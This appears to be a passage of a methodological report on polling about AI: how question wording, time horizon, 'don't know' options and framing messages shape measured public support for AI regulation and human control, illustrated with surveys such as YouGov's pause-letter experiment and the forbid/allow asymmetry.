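Participants selected themselves, so the results can't show what share of Americans, or of any other population, would want humans to stay in control. People who read a book on superintelligence, or visit the website of a group that worries about it, probably differ from the public on this subject. Neither the large number of answers nor weighting can fix that. Such a survey can still collect the range of views that interested people hold, which helps researchers write better answer options for a survey of a representative sample.

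### Why distance might matter

If a good experiment found that people answer differently about the distant future, one possible explanation would be construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. People asked about AI next year may think of a chatbot that got their bill wrong, while people asked about AI in 2080 may think of human freedom or the end of disease.

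The theory predicts what kind of reasons people will have, but not which side they will take. Abstract thinking could raise support for empowering AI among people who think of curing diseases and lower it among people who think of freedom. An experiment might find no change in the overall percentages even though many people had changed sides.

Teslo suggests something similar without mentioning the theory. Teslo thinks futures such as a world without work can sound wonderful in science fiction but lose their appeal when people think more concretely about living in them. If so, people should like these futures more the less they think about the details. The Blue Rose results don't obviously support this. A survey question gives respondents little time to imagine daily life without work, and most of them rejected the idea anyway.

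Some people are probably also more willing to give power to a future AI because they assume the safety problems will have been solved by then. But general optimism about the future of AI is rare. Pew Research Center (2025) found that only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Safety is only part of what people had in mind, since an AI can behave as intended and still put someone out of work, but the figure would probably be higher than 17% if most of the public assumed the safety problems would be solved.

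Expectations and support are closely related where researchers have measured both. In the 2018 survey, the correlation between the expected outcome of high-level machine intelligence and support for developing it was 0.69, so one statistically accounts for about 48% of the variation in the other (0.69²). People might well support a future AI more if they became convinced it would be safe and beneficial. But people who already liked the idea may also have made optimistic predictions to match.

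People who doubt that the distant future will affect them might answer carelessly, or accept risks that they would refuse if the question were about next year. One result from 2018 is consistent with this. Among people with the same level of support for AI in general, those aged 73 or older were more likely to support developing high-level machine intelligence. They had the least reason to fear for their jobs and could expect to live with the consequences for the shortest time. But most people of any age expected the technology within a decade or two, so probably few of them thought it irrelevant to their own lives. Many people in their seventies also have grandchildren, so they may care about what happens after their own lifetimes.

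Finally, the 2018 figures offer little evidence that uncertainty about the distant future explains the fall in support between the two technologies. The don't-know share rose by only two points, from 10% to 12%, and the neutral share by one, while opposition rose by five. The don't-know share was higher, at 18%, for the long-run impact on humanity, but that question asked for a prediction, and people who are unsure what a technology will do can still be quite sure that they don't want it.

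### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test all of this by randomly assigning each respondent one version of a question. The question might ask who should make the final decision on prisoners' parole, with these answers: an AI, a human with help from an AI, a human without AI, or not sure. The versions would differ in the period, either next year or fifty years from now, and in the AI, either like today's chatbots or far better than any judge at predicting who will reoffend. Each period would appear equally often with each kind of AI, so that researchers could separate the effect of the date from the effect of the AI's ability. A superhuman AI next year may sound odd, but the question could ask people to suppose that a company is about to release one.

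Further random variations would help to identify the cause of any difference between the two periods:

- To test whether people assume that safety problems will be solved, half of the versions would state that independent tests over many years had found the AI safe. If the assumption is the cause, the difference should mostly disappear when both periods come with this statement.
- To test abstract thinking, half would describe a particular prisoner, the hearing and the way the AI presents its decision. The difference should shrink when the distant case is as detailed as the near one. Respondents could also explain their answers in a sentence, and coders who don't know which version they saw could judge how abstract each reason is.
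- To test personal relevance, some versions would remind people that their children or grandchildren would live under the system.

Researchers can test whether uncertainty explains a change in answers without adding another version of the question. If uncertainty is the only cause, more people should choose "not sure" for the distant future, but the rest should divide among the other answers in about the same proportions as they do for the nearer period.

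The experiment would need a large sample. Suppose that the real difference between the two periods is 5 points and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it. For answers near 50%, the number of respondents for each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25/0.05² = 1,568

or 3,136 altogether. The 1.96 is the usual allowance for chance, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. To find out whether the statement about safety shrinks the difference by 5 points, the researchers would have to compare two differences, each of which is subject to chance. That takes four times as many people, about 12,500. Most polls on AI interview between 1,000 and 5,000, so they could detect a moderate effect of distance but would struggle to explain it.

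Repeating the experiment every few years would separate the effect of distance from changes in opinion over time. Each round would ask some respondents about a relative period, such as "ten years from now", and others about a fixed year, such as 2040. News about AI would affect both groups, but only the fixed year would get closer with each round. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave forecasts for 2028, which was then ten years away but is now in the near future.

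## What do "don't know" answers hide?

On some AI questions only 2% of respondents say they are unsure, while on others more than a third do. Some of these respondents have never thought about the subject, and others have a definite view that none of the options expresses. People also say "don't know" because two answers seem equally good, because they don't recognise a name, or because they want to finish the survey.

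### Which questions leave people unsure

Most people can say how they feel about AI. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters how concerned they were that terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI. Only 2% were not sure. About 11% of the same voters took neither side on a plan for the federal government to test advanced AI before its release. Judging a plan is harder than worrying about misuse because it requires some idea of how well the plan would work.

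The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has a wider range of questions, all from its June survey of likely voters.

| Question | Not sure |
|---|---|
| More excited or more concerned about AI? | 6% |
| Should the most powerful AI have a guaranteed off switch? | 9% |
| Regulatory guardrails or a temporary ban on more powerful AI? | 13% |
| Regulatory guardrails or no regulation? | 14% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation? | 19% |
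| No new local data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules? | 22% |

The first figure is low partly because respondents could choose "totally neutral", and 19% did. The off-switch statement was one of three presented without an opposing argument, and 9% or 10% of respondents were unsure about each. When the institute described a policy and gave the case for and against it, 15% to 20% were unsure. The opposing arguments may have made people hesitate, or the policies may have been harder to judge.

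More people were also unsure when they had to choose between a ban and no regulation than when they chose between guardrails and either of those options. The extra five or six points probably include people who wanted moderate regulation but said "not sure" because neither answer offered it.

Many more people give no opinion when a poll asks about an unfamiliar name. In a January poll for Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who has been famous for much longer, the figure was 18%.

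Uncertainty was also common in an older poll, published for Elon University in *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024). In October 2023, Ipsos asked 1,021 American adults from a probability-based panel how the increased use of AI would affect people's daily lives. Twenty-three percent didn't know, while 29% expected more harm than good, 17% expected more good than harm and 31% expected an equal mixture.

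Even more people (38%) were unsure whether anyone could design AI programs that consistently make decisions in people's best interest in complex situations. The rest split evenly, with 31% saying it was possible and 31% saying it wasn't. It would be accurate to report that 69% of Americans did not say such programs were possible, but fewer than half of that group said they were impossible.

The Elon poll offers little evidence that people are less sure about a distant period. It also covered AI's effects on 15 aspects of life by 2040, and an average of 23% of respondents were not sure, the same share as for the question about daily life, which named no year. Across the 15 aspects, the share ranged from 17% for privacy to 30% for inequality of wealth. The subject seems to have mattered more than the date, although the questions differed in other ways too.

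Don't-know answers can also create a false difference between two groups. Rainie and Anderson also asked about 250 experts the 2040 questions, and the experts' published answers include no "not sure". Of these experts, 79% expected AI's effect on privacy to be more negative than positive, compared with 66% of the public. Among members of the public who gave an opinion, it was 80%. On inequality of wealth, 70% of experts and 37% of the public expected a mostly negative effect, and excluding people who were unsure raises the public's figure only to 54%. Experts therefore seem to have been more pessimistic than the public about inequality but not about privacy. The experts were not a random sample of their field, so the comparison is rough.

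### Unsure about the president, sure about themselves

*Trump and AI* (2026) is a one-page topline from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026. Respondents were unsure about President Trump's AI policy far more often than about their own priorities. The topline names neither the pollster nor the sponsor, so readers can't take the sponsor's interests into account.

| Question | Answers | Not sure |
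|---|---|---|
| Your own priority for AI | 76% safety, 12% innovation | 11% |
| Trump's priority for AI | 13% safety, 55% innovation | 32% |
| Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% approve, 52% disapprove | 29% |

People can state their own priority without knowing anything about AI policy, but they need to have followed the news to know the president's.

But lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of the "don't know" answers. About a third of voters in each party were unsure which goal Trump put first, yet 42% of Republicans and only 10% of Democrats were unsure whether they approved of his AI policy. Since 86% of Democrats disapproved of the policy and 34% didn't know which goal he put first, at least 20% must have done both. They may have objected to something else, such as data centres. Many were probably judging the policy by their general opinion of Trump, since 95% of Democrats disapproved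 of his performance overall. So a small share of "don't know" answers doesn't mean people know much about a subject.

Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's overall performance but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Disapproval was also lower for AI policy, at 18% compared with 23%. Nearly all of the gap in approval was due to more people answering "not sure". Some of these Republicans may have heard nothing about the policy, while others may have disliked it but been reluctant to criticise a president they supported. Among Republicans who gave an opinion, 69% approved of the policy (40/58).

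Two polls can also seem to disagree because their don't-know shares differ. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published the day before the likely-voter survey began, found that 57% of adults thought Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% thought he had handled it well. The figures in *Trump and AI* were 52% and 19%. But the polls agree closely among people who took a side, with a favourable share of 29% in the UMass survey (23/80) and 27% in *Trump and AI* (19/71).

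### Who says "not sure"

Women, people without a college degree and people who voted for neither main candidate in 2024 are more likely to be unsure about AI policy, according to detailed results from the AI Policy Institute (2026).

| Group | Guardrails or no regulation | Temporary ban or no regulation | Shared safety standards with other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| Women | 18% | 22% | 24% |
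| College degree | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| No college degree | 17% | 20% | 21% |
| Ages 18 to 34 | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Ages 65 and over | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| Voted for Harris in 2024 | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Voted for Trump in 2024 | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| Voted for neither | 32% | 33% | 28% |

Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error for comparing men and women is about 6.5 points after allowing for weighting, and only two of the three gender gaps in the table exceed it. But on each of the survey's last 14 questions, women were unsure more often than men, and people without a degree were unsure more often than graduates. This suggests a real tendency, though the evidence is weaker than 14 separate surveys would provide, because the same people answered every question.

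In the same survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, so women's uncertainty doesn't mean they care less about it. Women may know less about particular policies, or men may be more willing to guess.

Men and women also differ in how often they answer "don't know", which hides part of their disagreement. Asked to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, 68% of women and 58% of men chose the ban, a gap of 10 points. Among those who took a side, the gap was 18 points (87% of women and 69% of men).

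About a third of people who voted for neither candidate were unsure on two of the three questions, probably because this group is less interested in politics. The institute surveyed only likely voters, so the don't-know share might well be higher among all adults, who include many people who never vote.

### When the unsure could decide the result

In a poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, respondents could support either unregulated AI development or a ban on research to improve AI. Unregulated development got 34%, the ban got 30% and 36% were unsure. The unsure respondents could give either option a majority.

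A journalist who left out unsure respondents would report that 53% supported unregulated development (34/64) and 47% supported a ban (30/64). Those figures correctly describe the 64% of respondents who chose a side. Applying them to the whole public assumes that the unsure would split in the same proportions if they made up their minds.

The opposite approach is to assume nothing about which way the unsure lean. If all of them chose the ban, support for unregulated development would stay at 34%, and if all of them chose unregulated development, it would rise to 70% (34 + 36). Neither extreme is likely, but if everyone eventually chose one of the two answers, support would fall somewhere between 34% and 70%. Unregulated development would have a majority if more than 44% of the unsure chose it (16 of the 36 points), and the ban would have one if fewer did. We can't tell from the poll which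 is more likely.

Even this wide range holds only if everyone is willing to choose one of the two policies. A person who wants AI companies to follow safety rules but continue their research supports neither. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so many of the unsure may hold this view, and counting those people as potential supporters of either extreme would misrepresent them.

The lack of a moderate answer probably doesn't account for all of the 36%. The AI Policy Institute also asked people to choose between a ban and no regulation, and only 19% were unsure, while 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. But that ban was temporary, lasting only until research proved more powerful systems safe. A ban on the research itself is much harsher, and some people may have been reluctant to choose it even though they also disliked having no rules.

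Unsure respondents could not have changed which answer came first in the institute's survey. Even if all 19% had chosen no regulation, that option would have had 36%, compared with 63% for the ban. Unsure respondents can reverse a result only if their share is larger than the lead, which was 46 points in the institute's poll and 4 points in Searchlight's.

Assuming that unsure respondents resemble everyone else is also risky. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed and 11% were unsure. Dividing the unsure in proportion would give 90% for rules and 10% for speed. But when Fox News asked registered voters in May 2026 whether protecting the public or innovation mattered more, nearly everyone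 took a side, with 80% choosing protection and 19% innovation. That is close to the split Gallup would have found if almost all its unsure respondents had chosen speed. The two polls differed in population and wording, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to doubt the proportional method.

### Opinions about an imaginary law

People sometimes give an opinion when "don't know" would be the only honest answer. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues showed this by asking whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short University of Cincinnati article about Bishop's work. Bishop called these answers pseudo-opinions because people gave them on the spot without having had a view before.

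Far fewer people gave an opinion on the act when the survey made it easy not to. In one of Bishop's experiments, described by HuffPost, 24% gave an opinion when the question had no such option, but only 4% did when it offered "haven't thought much about this issue". When interviewers in other surveys first asked whether people had an opinion at all, the share giving one fell from a third to about one in ten.

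In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) tested the effect further with a split-ballot (wording) experiment on three imaginary issues, which they then repeated. They concluded that people invent opinions largely because they feel pressure to answer. This pressure can come from the form of the question or from the way an interviewer responds to "don't know".

HuffPost and YouGov later asked about the same imaginary law online, where there is no interviewer to impress and "unsure" is usually one of the listed answers. This time 85% were unsure, 9% wanted to repeal the law and 6% didn't. So even with "unsure" listed, 15% gave an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. Most current AI polls are also online, so their respondents probably feel less pressure to give an opinion than Bishop's did.

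Jon Krosnick, an American political psychologist, gave pollsters a reason to be cautious about offering "don't know". People may choose it to save effort, even if they would have found an opinion after a little thought. To answer a question properly, they have to understand it, search their memory, form a judgement and match it to one of the options. Some take the easiest acceptable answer instead, which Krosnick called satisficing. They may pick the first reasonable option or agree with whatever the statement says, but "don't know" can be easier still. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when a question is hard and when people have less skill or motivation for answering it.

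In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues examined nine experiments in three household surveys. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education or put little effort into the survey, and more people chose it towards its end. Offering the option did not make the remaining answers more consistent over time, as it should have if it had mainly removed answers from people with no real opinion.

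Bishop's and Krosnick's results are compatible. Nobody can have a real opinion about an imaginary law, so "don't know" is always more accurate than an answer for or against it. On a real subject such as AI, offering "don't know" removes some invented opinions but also some real ones that people didn't bother to work out. The share of people who have no view could therefore be above the don't-know share in one poll and below it in another.

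### Are opinions about advanced AI real?

A sceptic could argue that most answers about advanced AI are pseudo-opinions. Few people have thought about whether Congress should regulate systems that don't yet exist, and polls often have to explain the subject before asking about it. In the Elon poll, 59% of adults had heard only a little about AI and another 9% had heard nothing. More people have heard of it since, but using a chatbot teaches them little about how governments might regulate superintelligence.

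*Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* supports part of this argument with a real law, the USA Patriot Act, which expanded the American government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In several experiments, reported opinions of the act varied greatly with small changes to the question's wording, content and answer options. The paper's explanation is that people who know little about a law build an answer from clues in the question. If so, a poll can partly create the opinion it reports.

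The main reply is that different polls about AI get similar results. Gallup found 80% in favour of keeping safety rules, Fox News found 80% who put protecting the public first, and the unnamed pollster found 76% who put safety first. The AI Policy Institute's survey asked about government oversight in eight differently worded questions. Between 59% and 78% chose or supported it each time, and it always led by at least five to two. However, the same people answered all eight questions, and they may have wanted to seem consistent.

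Stable poll results don't by themselves show that people have thought about AI. Random answers to a question with two options would also be stable, with about 50% choosing each option in every poll. Random answers can't explain majorities of 76% or 80%, but a shared habit might. "Safety" sounds sensible, so people who have never thought about AI may choose it in poll after poll. That explanation is less convincing when the question says that safety could slow AI development and most people still choose it, as they did in Gallup's poll.

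Overall opinions of AI are also less stable than these majorities. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Views that changed within a month may not have been very firm, though many people may have had good reasons to change them, since they were hearing both good and bad news about AI.

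A better test is to ask the same people twice. The political scientist Philip Converse compared interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that on some issues many changed sides as if at random. The national percentages could stay steady because the changes cancelled out. The AI polls compared here interviewed different people each time, so they can't rule out the same kind of switching. Pew could run such a test fairly easily with its panel.

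For now, the most plausible view is that many people have a real preference for caution but no settled opinion on particular policies. They can use that preference to answer a question about a policy they have just read about. For example, 80% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents took a side on whether Congress should give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI systems, though most had probably never heard of the office. The question explained what the office does and gave arguments for and against the proposal, so the 64% who supported it had something real to base their view on, unlike Bishop's respondents. But their support may depend heavily on that explanation.

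Opinions on international cooperation seem particularly unsettled. Fox News found that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. A few weeks later, the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on "shared safety standards", which it compared to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. In that poll, 55% were in favour, 26% were against and 19% were unsure. Among Republicans, 49% were in favour and 33% were against.

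## How much do the words alone change the answer?

In experiments on AI, changing a few words has usually moved the answers by a few percentage points at most. Messages that contain arguments can have larger effects, but they change what people believe about AI much more than whether they want to regulate it. The main reason to be cautious about concluding that wording matters little is an experiment on free speech from more than 80 years ago, in which changing a single verb moved the result by about 20 points.

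Only a wording experiment can measure the effect of words alone. Fox News and the AI Policy Institute got different answers on international cooperation, but they also interviewed different people and offered different options, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the phrase "shared safety standards".

### "Forbid" and "allow"

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?*, an article for CBS News, that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. The two figures should have been about equal, because not allowing the speeches means forbidding them.

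*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%. These and Frankovic's 75% and 54% can both be correct if Frankovic's leave out people with no opinion, who would then make up about 17% of those asked about allowing the speeches (1 − 62/75) and 15% of those asked about forbidding them (1 − 46/54). Among all respondents, most would not allow the speeches, but fewer than half would forbid them.

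Researchers later found the same asymmetry in several countries, including West Germany and the Netherlands, but its size varied. Frankovic reports two 1989 tests from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Subject | Would not allow | Would forbid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (Rugg) | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Marriage between Black and white people (1989) | 32% | 19% | 13 points |
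| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 35% | 34% | 1 point |

In New Zealand in the same year, 13% agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them.

Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's test with about 6,300 people in 36 samples and count the effect among those that replicated. Their estimate of its size is hard to use, though, because it corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, far more than Rugg found. That gap may mostly reflect people who favour free speech saying yes to one question and no to the other.

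One explanation for the asymmetry is that people without a firm view say no to both questions. They don't mind the speeches enough to forbid them or like them enough to allow them. Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz supported this explanation in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. The explanation also fits Rugg's figures, in which 54% of people with an opinion would forbid the speeches and 25% would allow them. That leaves about 21% who would have said no to either question, and so would have appeared to tolerate the speeches under one wording and oppose them under the other.

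The word "forbid" suggests an authority and a penalty, while "allow" can suggest approval. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* cites earlier research suggesting that people look for extra reasons before agreeing to a ban, partly so they can defend it to others.

The researcher Bregje Holleman combined the results of many such tests in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* and found that people were generally more likely to say no to "forbid" than yes to "allow". In a later paper, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, Holleman concluded from experiments that both questions measure the same attitude equally well, but that people translate it into "yes" or "no" differently depending on the verb. If so, neither 75% nor 54% is the true level of opposition in Rugg's survey. A pollster who asked both versions could treat the gap between the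 results as a rough sign of how many people have no firm view.

The choice between "forbid" and "allow" may also affect how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three Polish experiments in which 655 participants gave their views on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places, then read arguments on both sides. Those who considered whether to forbid something moved further from their original view than those who considered whether to allow it. The researchers suggest that "forbid" makes people more cautious, so they judge the arguments more evenly.

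### What the asymmetry suggests for AI

These experiments were about speeches, marriages and barbecues, so any conclusion about AI is an inference. Suppose a pollster asks whether courts should allow AI to make the final decision on parole. Someone who has never thought about it may say no, and may also say no if asked whether the law should forbid it. The first poll would count that person as opposed to empowering AI, and the second as opposed to controlling it. If most respondents answered this way, newspapers could accurately report either that most people reject AI judges or that most people reject a ban on them.

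"Empower" and "control" probably affect answers somewhat differently from "allow" and "forbid", and may make the public look more cautious. Giving AI new powers sounds like a change, which people without a firm view may be reluctant to approve. They may also readily agree to "control", which is much milder than "forbid" and sounds prudent. Researchers could test this by asking a sample about the same decision, with each of the four verbs randomly assigned to a quarter of respondents.

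The asymmetry should matter less where most people have made up their minds. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten adults would leave parole or hiring to an unsupervised AI. Even an effect as large as Rugg's would not bring that group close to a majority.

### Three ways to ask about a pause

In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on developing some large AI systems. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about it on April 3. The question mentioned the letter and its signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether people would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent supported a pause, including 41% who strongly supported it, and 13% opposed it.

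That question gave only one side's argument. To test whether this had influenced the result, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions between April 7 and 11. The first asked about the pause without any argument. The second repeated the original wording. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and endangered research with enormous social and economic benefits.

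The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a similar question later that month. It told people only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, included the view of others who disagreed, and offered a neutral option.

| Version | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, the letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
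| YouGov, the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | 51% | 25% | 67% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, which fits the percentages, but the experiment was small. About 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 7.5 points. Support was 4 points higher when the question mentioned the letter, so the real effect could have been zero or as much as 11 points. An effect as large as Rugg's is very unlikely given these results, but a moderate one is still possible.

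The original wording got 69% on April 3 and 61% a week later. This 8-point drop is twice the largest gap between YouGov's three versions. In the second survey, the question came after a series of questions about human extinction, and YouGov interviewed only citizens. News of the letter was also a week older.

Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain why it found less support than YouGov. But YouGov's third version also gave both sides, and support hardly fell. The neutral option doesn't explain much of the gap either. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 24% took neither side (20% were neutral and 4% didn't know), compared with about 20% on YouGov's third version. Among people who took a side, support was still 8 points lower in the Rethink Priorities survey. That survey used a separate sample of 2,444 adults from Prolific, so the difference may come from who was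 surveyed rather than the wording.

All of these surveys are too old to measure current support for a pause, so they are more useful as evidence about wording. Even with the least favourable wording, support was twice as high as opposition, at a time when most people had only just heard of the proposal.

### Other names and other dates

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a 2018 survey in which 82% of respondents agreed that AI, robots or both should be carefully managed. The researchers randomly chose which term each person saw. On a scale where 1 means "tend to agree" and 2 means "totally agree", average agreement was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots". These differences could easily be due to chance. The share of people who answered "don't know" was also similar across the terms, between 10% and 13%.

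Hardly anyone objects to careful management, which helps explain the result. About half of the respondents totally agreed, so a more alarming word had limited room to raise agreement. A more reassuring word could still have lowered it, but none of the three did so by much.

People did distinguish between the technical terms. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked which of ten applications used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", again choosing the term at random. The term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search and industrial robots. So the word "robots" may have made people think of different machines than "AI" did, without changing their support for careful management.

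Zhang and Dafoe also used the survey to test the effect of the time horizon. They asked about AI's effect on jobs and randomly assigned respondents to a question that named no period, 10 years, 20 years or 50 years. The answers didn't differ by more than chance would explain, and about a quarter of respondents in each group had no opinion. This is some evidence that naming a period may have little effect on its own, but respondents were predicting what AI would do to jobs, not saying how much power it should have.

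In a 2023 experiment by Choi, people saw greater risks in AI, but not greater benefits, when they read that its effects would come in the near future rather than the distant future. People who see more risk in near-term AI may also want more control over it, but that would need a separate test.

### Human-like descriptions of AI

Critics often object to describing AI with words such as "think" and "decide", because such words may lead people to overestimate it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested whether this language changes people's views. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned them seven or eight pages to read about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products).

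Each topic had two versions with the same facts. One version said that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 718 people in the four main groups.

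The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. To test whether the language matters, the researchers compared the average change in answers in the groups that read human-like language with the change in those that didn't.

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control. The result was inconclusive for the remaining measure, whether AI would match human teachers. The researchers used Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can support the conclusion that an effect is absent or very small.

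The evidence on loss of control favoured no effect for recommendation systems but was inconclusive for language models on their own. People may already have heard language models described in human terms so often that a few more pages made little difference. The study can't show what years of such language have done, and the researchers say repeated exposure might still matter.

A fifth group, with 97 people after exclusions, read articles about the dangers of AI, including one comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. They also used more human-like language to describe a chatbot conversation. But the evidence that the articles changed their views on loss of control was inconclusive, and their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed.

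This part of the study is weaker, because the researchers only compared the group's answers before and after reading. The questions on safety testing were also different the second time, which may explain some of the change. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between human-like and neutral language, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order. The finding about AI's effect on society is more convincing, since it came from a single question and the evidence was extremely strong.

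A German experiment with 862 people did find an effect of style. An article that stressed progress increased trust in AI, and wording that made AI sound like a machine increased it further. The American study did not measure trust, so the two results are compatible. Such wording may make AI seem more dependable without changing whether people think humans could lose control of it.

### Arguments for and against AI

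Short arguments have had small effects on support for AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans a sentence about how AI could improve lives and others a sentence about its dangers, including that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% with neither sentence, 59% with the positive one and 55% with the negative one.

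Longer messages seem to change answers more. In May 2024, American researchers randomly assigned 3,165 people to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, one on its risks, or only a brief definition of AI. The two articles were each a little over 400 words and covered the same subjects, such as health care and education. On education, the positive article described teaching tailored to each student, while the negative one warned that students might never learn to write. The researchers concluded that such framing strongly influences people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it.

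*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) shows how far an argument's effect extends. The researchers randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy and help cut emissions, and two read that it consumed as much energy as whole nations. In each pair, one group read the message as coming from a scientist and the other read it as news coverage. The fifth group read nothing.

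Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the average difference from the group that read nothing.

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

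The messages had a large effect on beliefs about the environment but only a small one on support for regulation. The group that read nothing averaged 41.7 on regulation, and the average after the positive message was about 37, still well on the side of stricter rules.

The evidence that positive messages lowered support for regulation is weak, although Brodeur and colleagues report this effect in their summary. They had predicted the direction of the effect, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only results in that direction as evidence. Even so, if the messages had no effect, a fall of at least 4.2 points would occur about 7% of the time, above the usual limit of 5%. The rise in support after negative messages passed this test, at 2.7%, but would narrowly fail the more common two-sided test, at about 5.4%.

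The results for subsidies show how much it matters whether an argument is about the policy in question. The positive message focused on energy efficiency in buildings, which is also the purpose of the subsidized AI-enabled heating and cooling. It raised support for the subsidies more than three times as much as it lowered support for regulation. The negative message was about AI in general and had a smaller effect on support for the subsidies.

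The message's source, a scientist or a journalist, affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. Participants who read any message also rated themselves about four or five points less informed about AI and the environment on a 100-point scale. Perhaps some had realised how little they knew, which would help explain why a short text could change their beliefs so much.

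### Comparing the effects

The experiments used different measures, but dividing each change in the average by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison. A change of 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100 is 10% of the scale's length, which is how far the average would move if 10% of people switched from one end to the other.

| Change | Outcome | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Not allow" instead of "forbid" | Opposition to speeches against democracy | 21 points |
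| Adding the open letter and its fears | Support for a six-month pause | 4 points |
| Adding the critics' reply to the letter | Support for a six-month pause | 1 point |
| "Robots" instead of "AI" | Agreement that it needs careful management | 2% of the scale |
| One sentence on AI's dangers | Support for developing AI | 3 points |
| A message on AI's energy use | Belief that AI is good for the environment | 15% of the scale |
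| A message on AI's energy use | Support for environmental regulation | 3% of the scale |

The evidence only partly supports the idea that small wording changes have little effect on answers and arguments have more. The word "robots" and human-like language had little effect, while the messages about the environment had a large one. But the arguments in the pause question had no more effect than many wording changes, and the largest effect in the table came from a single verb.

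A new name for AI gives people no new reason to want more or less control over it, so those who already have a view can keep it. A message can give them a reason, especially if it contains facts they didn't know. That may be why a text about energy use changed beliefs about the environment so much. The warnings in the letter probably had less effect because many people had already heard similar ones in the news or in films.

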